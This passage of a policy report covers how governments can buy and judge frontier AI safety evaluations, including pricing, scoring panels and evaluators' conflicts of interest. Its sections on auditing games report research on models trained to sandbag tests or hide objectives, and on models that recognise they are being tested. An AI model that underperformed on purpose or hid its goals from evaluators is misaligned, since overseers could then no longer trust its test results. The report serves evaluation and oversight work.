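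Each main result should come with a range, the other plausible explanations, and a note of anything the evaluator couldn't see or publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful model. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

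The report should also cover whether the model could tell it was being tested. *EvalDetectBench* works with any test built on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, so the evaluator could measure how recognisable each suite is for a modest extra cost. If a model recognises nearly every task as a test, the buyer should put less weight on its good behaviour.

### Why payment must not depend on the findings

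If a buyer offers a €20,000 bonus whenever a €40,000 test uncovers a dangerous ability, the evaluator can earn more by interpreting borderline results as alarming. Many results are borderline because experts disagree about what a score means. If the buyer instead pays only for clear answers, the evaluator has a reason to hide its doubts. The buyer should therefore pay the full price for an inconclusive report that meets the acceptance criteria.

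Software companies pay outsiders for each flaw they find, which works because the company can confirm a flaw by reproducing it, though it can't confirm the absence of flaws this way. A government mostly wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability at all, so a careful evaluation that finds nothing is as useful to it as one that finds something. If it also wants to pay for individual flaws, it can run a separate bounty that the evaluator may not enter.

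Follow-up work can bring back the same incentive without the buyer noticing. If the buyer responds to a worrying test by ordering a €60,000 red-teaming exercise from the same firm, the firm earns €100,000 for an alarming report and €40,000 for a reassuring one. The buyer can remove most of this difference by committing in advance to a fixed number of exercises. Its €1 million for work orders would cover eight exercises and 12 model tests. The buyer would choose which models to red-team, including some that had passed their tests, and the evaluator would earn the same whatever it reported.

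## How a buyer can judge expertise it does not have

A careful evaluation and a careless one can both find nothing dangerous. Suppose one frontier model in ten has a dangerous cyber ability, which a good evaluator detects 90% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time. Over the 12 model tests in the hypothetical buyer's contract, the good evaluator has a 32% chance of finding nothing, and the poor one has a 69% chance. After three years, the buyer could easily still not know which kind it had hired. Yet a clean report from the good evaluator lowers the chance that a model has the ability from 10% to about 1%, while one from the poor evaluator lowers it only to about 7%.

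Economists call this kind of service a credence good because customers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are the usual example, but a bad safety evaluation can be harder to notice than a bad brake repair.

A weak tester's safeguard tests can easily give a buyer false reassurance. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a bidder that has reported being unable to get round a model's safeguards may not have tried for long enough. The effort needed also changes quickly. For some kinds of request, the institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as to break those of a model released six months earlier.

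Cheap tests can also mislead a buyer. The AI Security Institute found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured ability, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A buyer also cannot easily look up a bidder's record. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessments of frontier models vary widely in rigour, and developers' public reports often omit the methods and sometimes the evaluator's name.

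### How price weighting favours weak work

Suppose two firms bid for the 12 model tests, and both promise "thorough elicitation". One plans 33 days of work per test for €40,000, and the other plans 23 days for €28,000. Specialists who understood the plans would score the longer one 80% for quality and the shorter one 55%. Generalists comparing two well-written documents might score them 75% and 72%.

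The table uses the same price formula as before, which gives the lowest price full marks. Under DSIT's weights, the other 10 marks are for social value, and the firms tie on that.

| Who scores, and the weights | Bid at €40,000 a test | Bid at €28,000 a test |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 70 for quality and 20 for price | **70** | 58.5 |
| Generalists, 70 for quality and 20 for price | 66.5 | **70.4** |
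| Specialists, 50 for quality and 50 for price | 75 | **77.5** |

Under DSIT's weights, the cheaper bid gains six marks on price, so the scorers have to see a quality gap of nearly nine points to outweigh it, and the generalists see only three. With equal weights, the gap has to exceed 30 points, and even the specialists hire the weaker firm. If this happens a few times, careful firms will learn to plan fewer days or stop bidding.

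Article 67 of Directive 2014/24/EU lets the buyer fix the price and have firms compete on quality alone. If the buyer announces €40,000 a test, a firm that planned only 23 days has to offer something for the other €12,000. This removes the reward for offering less work at a lower price, but the generalists would still score the bids only three points apart, so a slightly better writer could win with the weaker plan.

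The Article also requires criteria that let the buyer verify what bidders claim. "At least four rounds of elicitation, with the model's score after each" is much easier to check, even for a generalist, than "thorough elicitation", which is too vague to verify.

### Asking the market first

Article 40 of the Directive lets a buyer consult suppliers, independent experts and other authorities before the tender opens, and use their advice to plan the purchase, as long as this doesn't distort competition. EU institutions can do the same under the Financial Regulation.

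The AI Office held workshops for evaluators on 13 December 2024 and 28 April 2025, before it opened its €9.08 million tender that July. Organisations had to submit abstracts of published work, which the Office would judge on technical quality and relevance (Werner, 2024, *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks*). The Office invited the selected organisations to present their methods. Participants could also join its Network of Evaluators, and the European Commission later let members use a shorter application for its 2026 workshop on evaluators' qualifications.

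The workshops, which were not formally part of the tender, let the Office's staff hear evaluators explain and defend their methods months before any bids arrived. A ministry could hold similar workshops with a dozen organisations in a day or two.

The most useful question a buyer can ask evaluators is probably how a lazy evaluator would save money on the contract. Evaluators are usually happy to describe their rivals' shortcuts, and the buyer can turn the answers into requirements. For example, if several mention that some firms run each task only once, the specification can require ten attempts at each. The buyer should publish what it learns so that the evaluators it spoke to don't gain an unfair advantage.

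### Who scores the bids

The buyer can also bring outside experts onto the scoring panel, and it should use more than one because experts make mistakes. If an expert's scores are typically off by about ten points, and one bid is really 15 points better than another, a single expert will rank the worse bid higher about 14% of the time. Averaging three experts' scores reduces this to about 3%. The calculation assumes their errors are independent, so they should write down their scores before they meet. At four days each and €1,200 a day, three experts would cost €14,400, about 1% of the €1.5 million budget.

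A ministry may find it hard to recruit three experts to score bids, but the European Commission has already vetted some candidates for another purpose. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sought 60 people to advise the AI Office and national authorities on the AI Act. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific work on AI, and no job or contract with an AI developer. Scoring bids is not one of the panel's tasks, but the Commission publishes members' names, CVs and declarations of interests, so a ministry could approach some of them individually. It would have to ask separately about ties to the bidders, since the panel's independence rule concerns ties to AI developers.

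Losing bidders can challenge the result, so an official should sit with the experts and make sure each score has a written explanation that a non-specialist can follow.

### Choosing bidders by their work

Selection criteria often use turnover or staff numbers because these are easy to check, but they are weak evidence of whether a bidder can test a frontier model. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that ten thousand less expert people can't replace a hundred highly expert ones in writing hard test questions, because they mostly produce easy and medium ones. METR, whose time-horizon estimates are widely cited in the field, had only 30 staff according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). A requirement for 100 staff would exclude METR and admit a large consultancy that had never tested a model.

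The buyer should ask each bidder for two past evaluations with full methods. It should accept redacted reports, since some of the best work is for governments or developers that don't allow publication. Its experts can then check whether the evaluator recorded how much effort it put into testing and admitted what it couldn't establish.

The staff who will do the work matter as much as the firm. Article 67 lets a buyer score their qualifications and experience where the quality of the staff significantly affects the work. The contract should then name those people and require the buyer's consent to replace them. Otherwise, a firm could win the contract with two senior researchers and then assign the work to two recent graduates.

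Certification would make this easier, but no established scheme exists yet, so for now buyers have to test evaluators themselves. In September 2026 California passed a law under which evaluators can earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations must have the designation by 2028 to act as official verifiers, but that developers don't have to use them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five organisations. In the UK, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that the AI Security Institute help set requirements and that the national accreditation service certify firms against them.

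### A practical test with a planted flaw

A buyer can ask shortlisted bidders to examine a model into which somebody has secretly trained a flaw. The buyer then knows the right answer without needing technical skill of its own. The AI Security Institute already uses a practical exercise to choose staff. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists a take-home work test followed by an interview about it.

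Researchers run similar exercises, called auditing games, and the auditors often lose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. Another team of three or four people tried to identify the two. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one of the five models correctly, because they missed one of the underperforming models and flagged the three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, no better than if they had flagged all five.

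In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent audited 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The agent made ten guesses in each run and succeeded if any was right. The paper also describes an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports an AI agent's results in the same game.

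| Game | Auditor | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams |
| Hidden objective | One AI agent | 13% of runs |
| Hidden objective | Many AI agents, with findings pooled | 42% of runs |
| Five models, two underperforming | Human team, 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models |
| Same five models | Same team, 80 more hours, with training | 2 of 5 models |
| 56 models with hidden behaviours | AI agent with ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs |
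| Same 56 models | AI agent with the best tool | 58.0% of runs |

Because these success rates are low, the test should include several flawed models. If a strong evaluator finds 60% of planted flaws and a weak one finds 30%, a test with one flawed model puts the strong one ahead only 42% of the time, and they tie 46% of the time. With five flawed models, the strong one comes out ahead 75% of the time. The test should also include some sound models, and bidders should lose marks for false alarms. Otherwise, a firm could get full marks by calling every model flawed.

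If the buyer tests bidders by asking them to find flaws in a model, it should set the difficulty carefully. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* found that auditors of language models needed some hint about the kind of flaw to look for, so the buyer should write one hint in advance and give it to every bidder.

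The buyer needs someone who isn't bidding, such as a national institute or a university group, to prepare the models and record each one's flaws before the test starts. It can't reuse a model once its flaws are known. It also shouldn't use the AuditBench models, because they are public, but it can run the public AuditBench agent on its own set. If the agent, which is free, finds as many flaws as a bidder does, the bidder should explain what its service adds.

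A 160-hour test, as long as the one in the sandbagging game, would take 20 days and cost €24,000 per bidder. Paying all 18 bidders to take it would cost €432,000, or 29% of the budget, so the buyer should shortlist first. Paying three would cost €72,000.

A bidder can do well in such a test without being good at the whole job. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, while Taylor and colleagues think the ones they planted may have been harder to find. The test also does not measure whether a bidder can write a risk model or run an uplift study. A quarter of the quality marks seems about right for it.

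### Checking during the contract

An evaluator that did careful work to win the contract may become less careful afterwards. The buyer can pay a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests. If the main evaluator is careless on four of its 12 tests and the buyer picks three of the 12 at random to repeat, the sample has about a 75% chance of including at least one of the four. The buyer should choose the sample after the main evaluator has delivered its reports, so that the evaluator can't take extra care on only those tests.

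The second evaluator should work from the model and the question, using its own elicitation and the same computing budget as the main evaluator. If it reruns the main evaluator's prompts, it will reproduce the scores along with any lack of effort behind them. It also shouldn't see the original report. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested AI auditors that reviewed work by two chains of AI agents. When no agent had raised an alarm about sound work, the auditors accused no one in any of 7,996 cases. When an agent had raised a false alarm, they blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases in one chain and 62.6% in the other. People may behave differently, but a reviewer who has read a confident report is probably more likely to agree with it.

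A buyer could also test an evaluator by issuing an ordinary work order for a model with a planted flaw that the buyer already knows about. Kalkar and colleagues point to the blind proficiency tests that forensic laboratories use, in which analysts don't know that a sample is a test. The contract should warn the evaluator that this may happen. The buyer would need to host the model itself, because otherwise the evaluator could compare it with a public copy.

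Repeating three tests would cost the hypothetical buyer €120,000, and one blind order would cost €40,000. Adding the scoring panel and the practical test brings the total for judging the evaluator to about €246,000, which is 16% of the buyer's budget and about the price of six model tests. A buyer that can't afford all four checks should keep the practical test and the panel, because a poor choice of evaluator affects every later test.

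### Technical staff in government

Someone has to read the reports, challenge weak plans and decide which tests to repeat, so at least one contract manager should have a technical background. At the AI Security Institute's pay rates, a fairly senior specialist earns £105,000 to £115,000 and costs about £128,000 a year with pension contributions. Half of that person's time for three years would cost about £192,000, or 13% of a £1.5 million contract, and another ministry could use the other half.

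Governments differ greatly in how many such people they have:

| Body | Size or budget | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | Recruiting at £65,000 to £145,000 |
| EU AI Office's evaluation unit | 36 staff | New enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| US centre (CAISI, now renamed) | $10 million a year | No permanent leader as of November 2026 |

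The UK figures come from the AI Security Institute. It pays less than private firms, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has still attracted leading specialists. Nearly half of the pay for its most senior grade is a technical allowance on top of the normal civil service salary, and other departments could copy this allowance. The rest of the government has less expertise to draw on, and in March 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned of persistent shortages of digital skills across government.

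*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports the EU figure. The unit is only slightly larger than METR, although it has to enforce a law as well as understand the tests. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand it to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Office would have trouble sparing even two people for each of the six lots.

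The US government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A House committee has approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Such turnover is a serious problem for a three-year contract, because the people who understood why the buyer chose an evaluator may have left before the first report arrives.

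### Why not do the work in-house?

A buyer skilled enough to judge an evaluation could arguably run one itself. This is partly true of the AI Security Institute, which already does much of its own testing.

For most buyers, though, checking a finding takes much less skill and time than producing it. If an evaluator reports that a model broke into a practice network, an engineer can follow the log and repeat the attack in a day or two, even if finding it took weeks. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, checking whether the evidence supported a guess about a hidden behaviour was easy, but coming up with the right guess was hard. In one case, a tool pointed the investigating agent towards programming-test formats, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles.

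A buyer without technical expertise will find it much harder to judge an evaluation when the evaluator finds nothing. There is no attack to repeat, so the only direct way to confirm the result is to search again, which takes as much skill as the original work. Planted flaws, repeated tests and records of effort give indirect evidence of how well the evaluator searches, but they can't confirm that a particular model is safe. The buyer will also struggle to judge the risk model. If it can't tell whether the evaluator has left out a likely form of attack, it will accept tests of the wrong thing, however well the evaluator runs them.

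A ministry with no technical staff should therefore borrow some before it buys, ideally from a national institute that already runs tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help with procurement, but they also warn against overstretching its technical staff. Specialists have less time to test models when they are scoring another department's bids.

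## Conflicts of interest among evaluators

The outside specialists a ministry brings in to judge bids usually come from the same small field as the bidders. A specialist may have written papers with a bidder, and the bidder may depend on the developers whose models it wants to test. Procurement law regulates some of these ties strictly but barely covers others.

### How evaluators depend on developers

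The most obvious conflict of interest arises when a developer pays its evaluator. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer has a reason to keep that developer happy, even if the developer never asks it to soften a finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* links the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard to auditors that relied on a few large clients.

Outsiders may not know that a developer has paid an evaluator. Epoch AI, a research group, released a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced a record score on them. Only then did Epoch disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train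 on the problems.

An evaluator can also acquire a conflict of interest when its ownership changes. Scale AI announced in February 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute had chosen it as an approved outside evaluator. In June, Meta bought 49% of the company and hired its chief executive. Scale said it was still independent and would not share customers' data with Meta, but Reuters reported that Google, its largest customer, planned to leave. A government with a three-year evaluation contract would want the right to end it after such a change.

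Evaluators that refuse developers' money can still depend on those developers. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made or directed by frontier developers' employees. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some from the UK's AI Security Institute. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens (units of model use), which METR calls "significant". It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would disrupt its work. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

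Evaluators' need for access affects their work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the project's design, which offered them a "silent exit". It said it had also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and had removed some supporting details without telling readers. Other evaluators probably make similar compromises without reporting them. Researchers who test models without a developer's cooperation risk losing access or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

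### Staff, donors and future contracts

Evaluators and developers recruit the same people. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with developers for staff who understand frontier safety research. A researcher who hopes to join a developer may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who has just left a developer may be too loyal or too hostile to it.

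Donors can also create conflicts of interest. METR's rule on donations covers developers' employees, but it might not cover an early investor who has never worked for a developer. Some donors support evaluators because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, which might make an evaluator more willing to report alarming results. Kalkar and colleagues note that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. A buyer can't sensibly ask bidders what they believe, but it can set thresholds before testing starts and require the evaluator to publish reassuring results as well as alarming ones.

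An evaluator that owns a test benefits if the buyer adopts it. SecureBio will fit its own Virology Capabilities Test into the AI Office's risk model for weapons. The test may well be the best available, but the AI Office needs someone other than SecureBio to confirm that.

An evaluator that wants its government contract renewed also has a reason to avoid telling the buyer that the buyer's risk model is wrong or that its favourite test is no longer useful. Strict limits on taking money from developers make this conflict worse, because they leave evaluators more dependent on governments.

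### Officials and outside scorers

Article 24 of Directive 2014/24/EU requires buyers to prevent, identify and remedy conflicts of interest among staff who run the procedure or can influence its outcome. Scotland's version, in *Rules Implementing the Public Contracts Directive* (2021), follows it closely. It covers any direct or indirect personal interest that "might be perceived to compromise their impartiality", so an official can have a conflict without having done anything wrong.

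Conflict-of-interest rules also matter for outside experts who score bids. In *eVigilo* (2015), a case about a Lithuanian tender for a public warning system, specialists named in the winning bid worked at the same university as some of the buyer's experts. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the losing bidder didn't have to prove the experts were actually biased, and that the buyer had to look for possible conflicts itself.

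In AI evaluation, a ministry would struggle to find three good experts to score bids who have no link to any bidder. Once it knows who has bid, it should ask each expert to list any jobs, grants, shares and joint papers involving the bidders over the past three years. Having supervised a bidder's lead researcher should probably disqualify an expert, but sharing a 40-author paper with a bidder's employee should not.

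### Bidders who helped to prepare the tender

Belgium once barred any firm that had carried out research or studies for a public contract from bidding for it. In *Fabricom* (2005), the Court of Justice accepted that such a firm might know more than its rivals, or might have shaped the contract in its own favour without meaning to. But it ruled that the firm must have a chance to show that its earlier work wouldn't distort competition.

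Article 41 of the EU Directive now contains this rule. It also requires buyers to share information with rival bidders, exclude an adviser only as a last resort, and record what they did. Local Government Lawyer suggests that buyers ask every participant about earlier involvement, investigate what they disclose, and judge the adviser's evidence before deciding.

When an evaluator bidding for a contract has already drafted a risk model for the buyer, the buyer can easily share that knowledge with other bidders by publishing the document and adding two weeks to the deadline. Publishing a private prototype test would spoil it, but the buyer could show it to shortlisted bidders under a confidentiality agreement. If even that were unsafe, the buyer would have a stronger case for excluding the firm that built the prototype. It should warn advisers of this possibility before hiring them.

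### Professional conflicting interests

An evaluator's income from AI developers falls into a third legal category, conflicting interests. Under Article 58(4) of the EU Directive, if a buyer establishes that a bidder has conflicting interests "which may negatively affect the performance of the contract", it may assume that the bidder lacks the required professional ability. This is optional, so a ministry in Berlin could instead accept the bidder and add safeguards.

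EU institutions have less freedom because Article 170 of the Financial Regulation (EUR-Lex) requires them to verify that a supplier has no professional conflicting interests before awarding it a contract. According to the EU Agency for Railways' *Professional conflicting interests*, the Regulation defines these as previous or ongoing professional activities that "affect or risk affecting" a supplier's capacity to work independently, impartially and objectively. This wording dates from 2024. An earlier dispute over a study of banking rules had shown that the previous version gave officials little help.

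### The BlackRock study

In July 2019 the European Commission invited bids for a study on how to build environmental, social and governance goals into EU banking rules. One of the nine bids came from BlackRock Investment Management, part of the world's largest asset manager. BlackRock managed investments in banks and fossil fuel companies, which the new rules could affect. It bid €280,000 for a contract that the Commission had estimated at €550,000.

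The Commission gave quality 70% of the marks and price 30%. Under the common formula in which the lowest price earns full marks, BlackRock would have received 30 marks for price and a rival bidding €550,000 about 15. With quality scored out of 100 before weighting, the rival would have needed a 21-point lead on quality to match BlackRock's total.

The Commission twice asked BlackRock to explain the price, and signed the contract in March 2020. A group of members of the European Parliament complained in April, and two similar complaints followed. The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, inspected the Commission's file and published a decision that November (European Ombudsman, 2020).

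The Commission argued that BlackRock invested other people's money, held a wide range of assets including renewables, and had little discretion in a largely technical study. It also counted BlackRock's information barrier, which separated the advisory team from the investment business, as a strength of the bid. The complainants replied that BlackRock gained when its clients did, and that the contractor could choose which evidence to use. The study also had to take account of work by two organisations to which BlackRock belonged. The complainants doubted that the Commission could monitor the barrier, and pointed to a BlackRock contract with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that allowed some senior executives to work on both sides of a similar barrier.

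Before the decision, a BlackRock spokesman described the unit's approach to the study as "wide-ranging and inclusive" and said it had involved academics, civil society, banks and supervisors (Fortune, 2020).

O'Reilly found that the Commission should have been more rigorous, and she questioned its conclusion that it had no legal grounds to exclude BlackRock. Officials had asked about State aid, labour law and prices charged to other public clients, but not whether BlackRock had bid low to gain influence or inside knowledge. The barrier between BlackRock's advisers and its investment team might keep confidential information from the investment team, but the advisers would still know what benefited their employer.

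Even so, O'Reilly did not find maladministration, because the rules were too vague. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman criticises Commission following BlackRock contract inquiry*, officials could find a conflict only in a very narrow range of professional cases. O'Reilly suggested clearer guidance for staff and asked the Commission to consider changing the Financial Regulation.

In 2024, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted a new version of the EU's rules. Its preamble says that bidders and their planned subcontractors should declare that they have no professional conflicting interests. The institution should then assess any conflicts that they declare or that it learns of otherwise, and an established conflict should lead to rejection. BlackRock's investment business would now be an "ongoing professional activity", so the Commission would find it much harder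 to treat the conflict as something it could manage later. Courts may still require the risk to be real and not hypothetical, as they did under the old rules.

### What carries over to AI

The AI Office uses its evaluation contracts to develop risk models and thresholds that support enforcement, much as the BlackRock study was meant to inform banking policy. Suppose a cloud company that sells access to a developer's models bids half the estimated price to write the thresholds for cyber offence. It might expect to make up the difference by learning how the regulator thinks, or by steering the regulator towards thresholds that the developer's models can pass. The AI Office should ask the company what it would gain from the contract besides the fee.

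A low price is a weaker warning sign when the evaluator is a non-profit, because donors often pay part of its costs. A non-profit can adequately explain a low price by identifying the grant that covers the gap, but a large company's low price remains a concern if it has no such explanation.

BlackRock also stood to be affected directly by the banking rules, while most specialist evaluators don't build frontier models. Their conflicts come through their clients, so the buyer can often avoid a conflict by choosing which models each evaluator tests. The Commission couldn't have divided a single study of banking rules this way.

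### British and American rules

The UK's Procurement Act 2023 requires the buyer to identify conflicts of interest, take reasonable steps to prevent them from giving any supplier an unfair advantage, and prepare a conflicts assessment before it publishes the tender or transparency notice. If a reasonable person might wrongly suspect a conflict, the buyer must also record how it will show that there isn't one. The buyer must keep the assessment under review and confirm in later notices that it has done so.

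The conflicts assessment covers ministers and people acting for the buyer, but not a supplier's income from developers as such. DSIT's notice for the National Physical Laboratory's £10.5 million contract records the assessment only as "Yes", so an outsider can't tell from it how the laboratory will handle its two roles of developing good practice for AI testing and helping companies to develop new testing products. A British buyer worried about developer income should write limits into the contract.

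American practice covers suppliers' conflicts more directly. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long required contracting officers to avoid, neutralise or mitigate significant conflicts before award. In a 1995 decision, *Aetna Government Health Plans*, the Government Accountability Office sorted them into three categories that still guide the field:

| Category | Example in AI evaluation | Usual remedy |
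|---|---|---|
| Biased ground rules | A firm writes the specification for a cyber suite and then bids to build it | Keep the firm out of the later competition |
| Unequal access to information | A firm reviews rivals' private test methods for the agency and then bids against them | Share the information or put up a firewall |
| Impaired objectivity | A firm tests a model made by its own client | Give that test to another firm |

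The Office generally accepts firewalls for unequal access to information but not for impaired objectivity, since separating two teams doesn't remove their firm's interest in pleasing a client. O'Reilly took much the same view of BlackRock's barrier.

### The same firms in several roles

Some evaluators already work for a government in more than one capacity. Technopolis Group helped the AI Office prepare the first code of practice for general-purpose AI. The firm now leads the lot on sociotechnical risks and will develop evaluations and a "technical compliance toolkit" to support enforcement of the AI Act. In its announcement, it presents the earlier work as a foundation for the new contract.

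This experience is useful and isn't clearly a legal conflict of interest. Article 41 concerns help with preparing a tender, while Technopolis describes help with preparing the code. The Financial Regulation's preamble gives a closer example, a company that evaluates a project in which it took part. But the new contract is for assessing models, not the quality of the code. The AI Office should keep those tasks separate and give any later review of whether the code works to somebody else.

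According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI, which also works on the lot for harmful manipulation, leads a team that will produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds for weapons risks and then assess models against them. Using one team for both jobs avoids having to explain the thresholds to a separate group of testers. But by the end of the contract, that team will have written most of the documents on which the AI Office will base its next tender, so it could shape the tender in its own favour, a risk known in American procurement as biased ground rules.

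METR earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. It also partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and with the developers whose models it tests. These ties do not show that METR's findings are biased, but a buyer would have trouble finding an experienced evaluator with fewer of them.

### Why a ban would backfire

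A buyer that rejected every bidder with any tie to a developer would reject METR, even though METR takes no money from developers. It might also reject nearly everyone else who has tested an unreleased model, because developers decide who gets access to those models.

Suppose eight firms could do the hypothetical buyer's cyber tests well, and each has a 70% chance of having had a tie to a developer in the past two years. If the buyer bans firms with such ties, there is a 55% chance that fewer than three remain and a 6% chance that none does. The chance of a weak field of bidders is probably higher, because the evaluators that developers trust with early access tend to be the experienced ones. A ban could leave the buyer choosing between consultancies that have never tested a frontier model.

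It is more practical to judge the tie for each model. A contract might include this clause:

> The evaluator will not test a model if, in the past 24 months, its developer has given the evaluator more than €20,000 in money, free computing or other benefits. The buyer may make an exception in writing, and the report must then state the amount.

Conflicts of interest are a good reason for a government to appoint more than one evaluator, even if several cost more to manage. If each evaluator has a 40% chance of being barred from testing a given model, a government with one evaluator will have no one to run the test 40% of the time. With three evaluators in a framework agreement, and conflicts that are independent of one another, that falls to about 6%.

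An EU institution must reject a bidder with an established conflict of interest, so it would have to be careful with such a clause. It should explain in the tender documents how models will be divided among evaluators, and check that each evaluator can work impartially on the orders it will receive.

### Disclosure, firewalls, cooling-off periods and income caps

Disclosure takes little effort and makes the other safeguards possible. The buyer should ask for amounts, because "we have worked with industry partners" could mean one free workshop or half the firm's income. It should also ask about the value of free computing, any shares that staff hold in developers, job offers to the people doing the tests, and any right a developer has to edit or delay a report. Bidders should update these disclosures every year. Disclosure doesn't remove bias, so the buyer still has to act on what bidders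 report.

The buyer can remove one of the evaluator's ties to the developer by paying for the computing. If each test needs €10,000 of model use, this costs €120,000 for all 12 tests, the price of three more tests. That is expensive, but the evaluator then owes the developer nothing for the work.

Firewalls help protect secrets, but they wouldn't stop a firm from wanting to please a paying client. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels that cover its relationships with developers and its funding as well as the models. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename, which helps prevent leaks from one developer's project to another's.

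A cooling-off period limits how soon people can move between an evaluator and a developer. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving government before they can work for a bank they examined. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests contractual cooling-off periods for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices, mainly to protect the developer's secrets. A ban on leaving for a developer could make hiring much harder for a small evaluator. Under a narrower, more realistic rule, staff would not test a former employer's models for a year, and they would stop testing a developer's models as soon as they started talking to it about a job.

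Income caps limit an evaluator's dependence on one client, but a percentage of total income can be misleading. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned $52 million from the company in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the pressure fell on the Houston office that served Enron. A 10% cap on the whole firm would have allowed this, while a non-profit with an income of €800,000 would exceed the same cap with a single €100,000 contract. The buyer should apply the cap to the team or business unit that does the work.

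The buyer should also check how much of an evaluator's income it provides. If it pays that non-profit €500,000 a year, it provides more than half of the non-profit's income, and the non-profit may find it hard to give the government unwelcome results. Publishing a summary of every report, on a date the buyer can't change, would reduce this pressure.

Finally, the buyer can have a second evaluator repeat some of the first one's tests, which catches a bias that only one of them has. The second evaluator should therefore have different clients and, if possible, a different type of funding. Two non-profits that rely on free access from the same developer might make the same allowances for it.

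A buyer with limited money should start with disclosure and per-model limits, then spend the rest on repeat tests of models whose developers have ties to the main evaluator. Firewalls and caps are worth adding for large firms with many clients.

### Developers as customers

Developers will soon buy much more of this work. Six of the companies that signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed under it to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

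A 2026 Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The developer picks and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so it may prefer one with a reputation for being easy to work with.

If the six companies in the accord each spent €2 million a year on audits, their €12 million total would be about four times the yearly average of the AI Office's €9.08 million tender. Governments would then compete with developers for the same specialists, and more of those specialists would have developers as clients to disclose.

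The EU's code of practice also creates demand for independent evaluators. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires developers that have signed it to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as Charnock and colleagues note. The code treats an evaluator as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. An ordinary fee presumably doesn't amount to financial dependence, or no paid evaluator would qualify, but the code doesn't set a percentage of an evaluator's income above which fees from one developer would.

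If the AI Office sets the bar for independence too high, there could be fewer outside evaluations, because a developer that searches early and still can't find a suitable evaluator may go ahead without one, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. A bar set too low would let a developer use a firm that depends on that developer's fees. A cap could limit the share of income that the team doing the evaluation earns from any one developer, and phasing it in over two or three years would give new evaluators time to find other clients.

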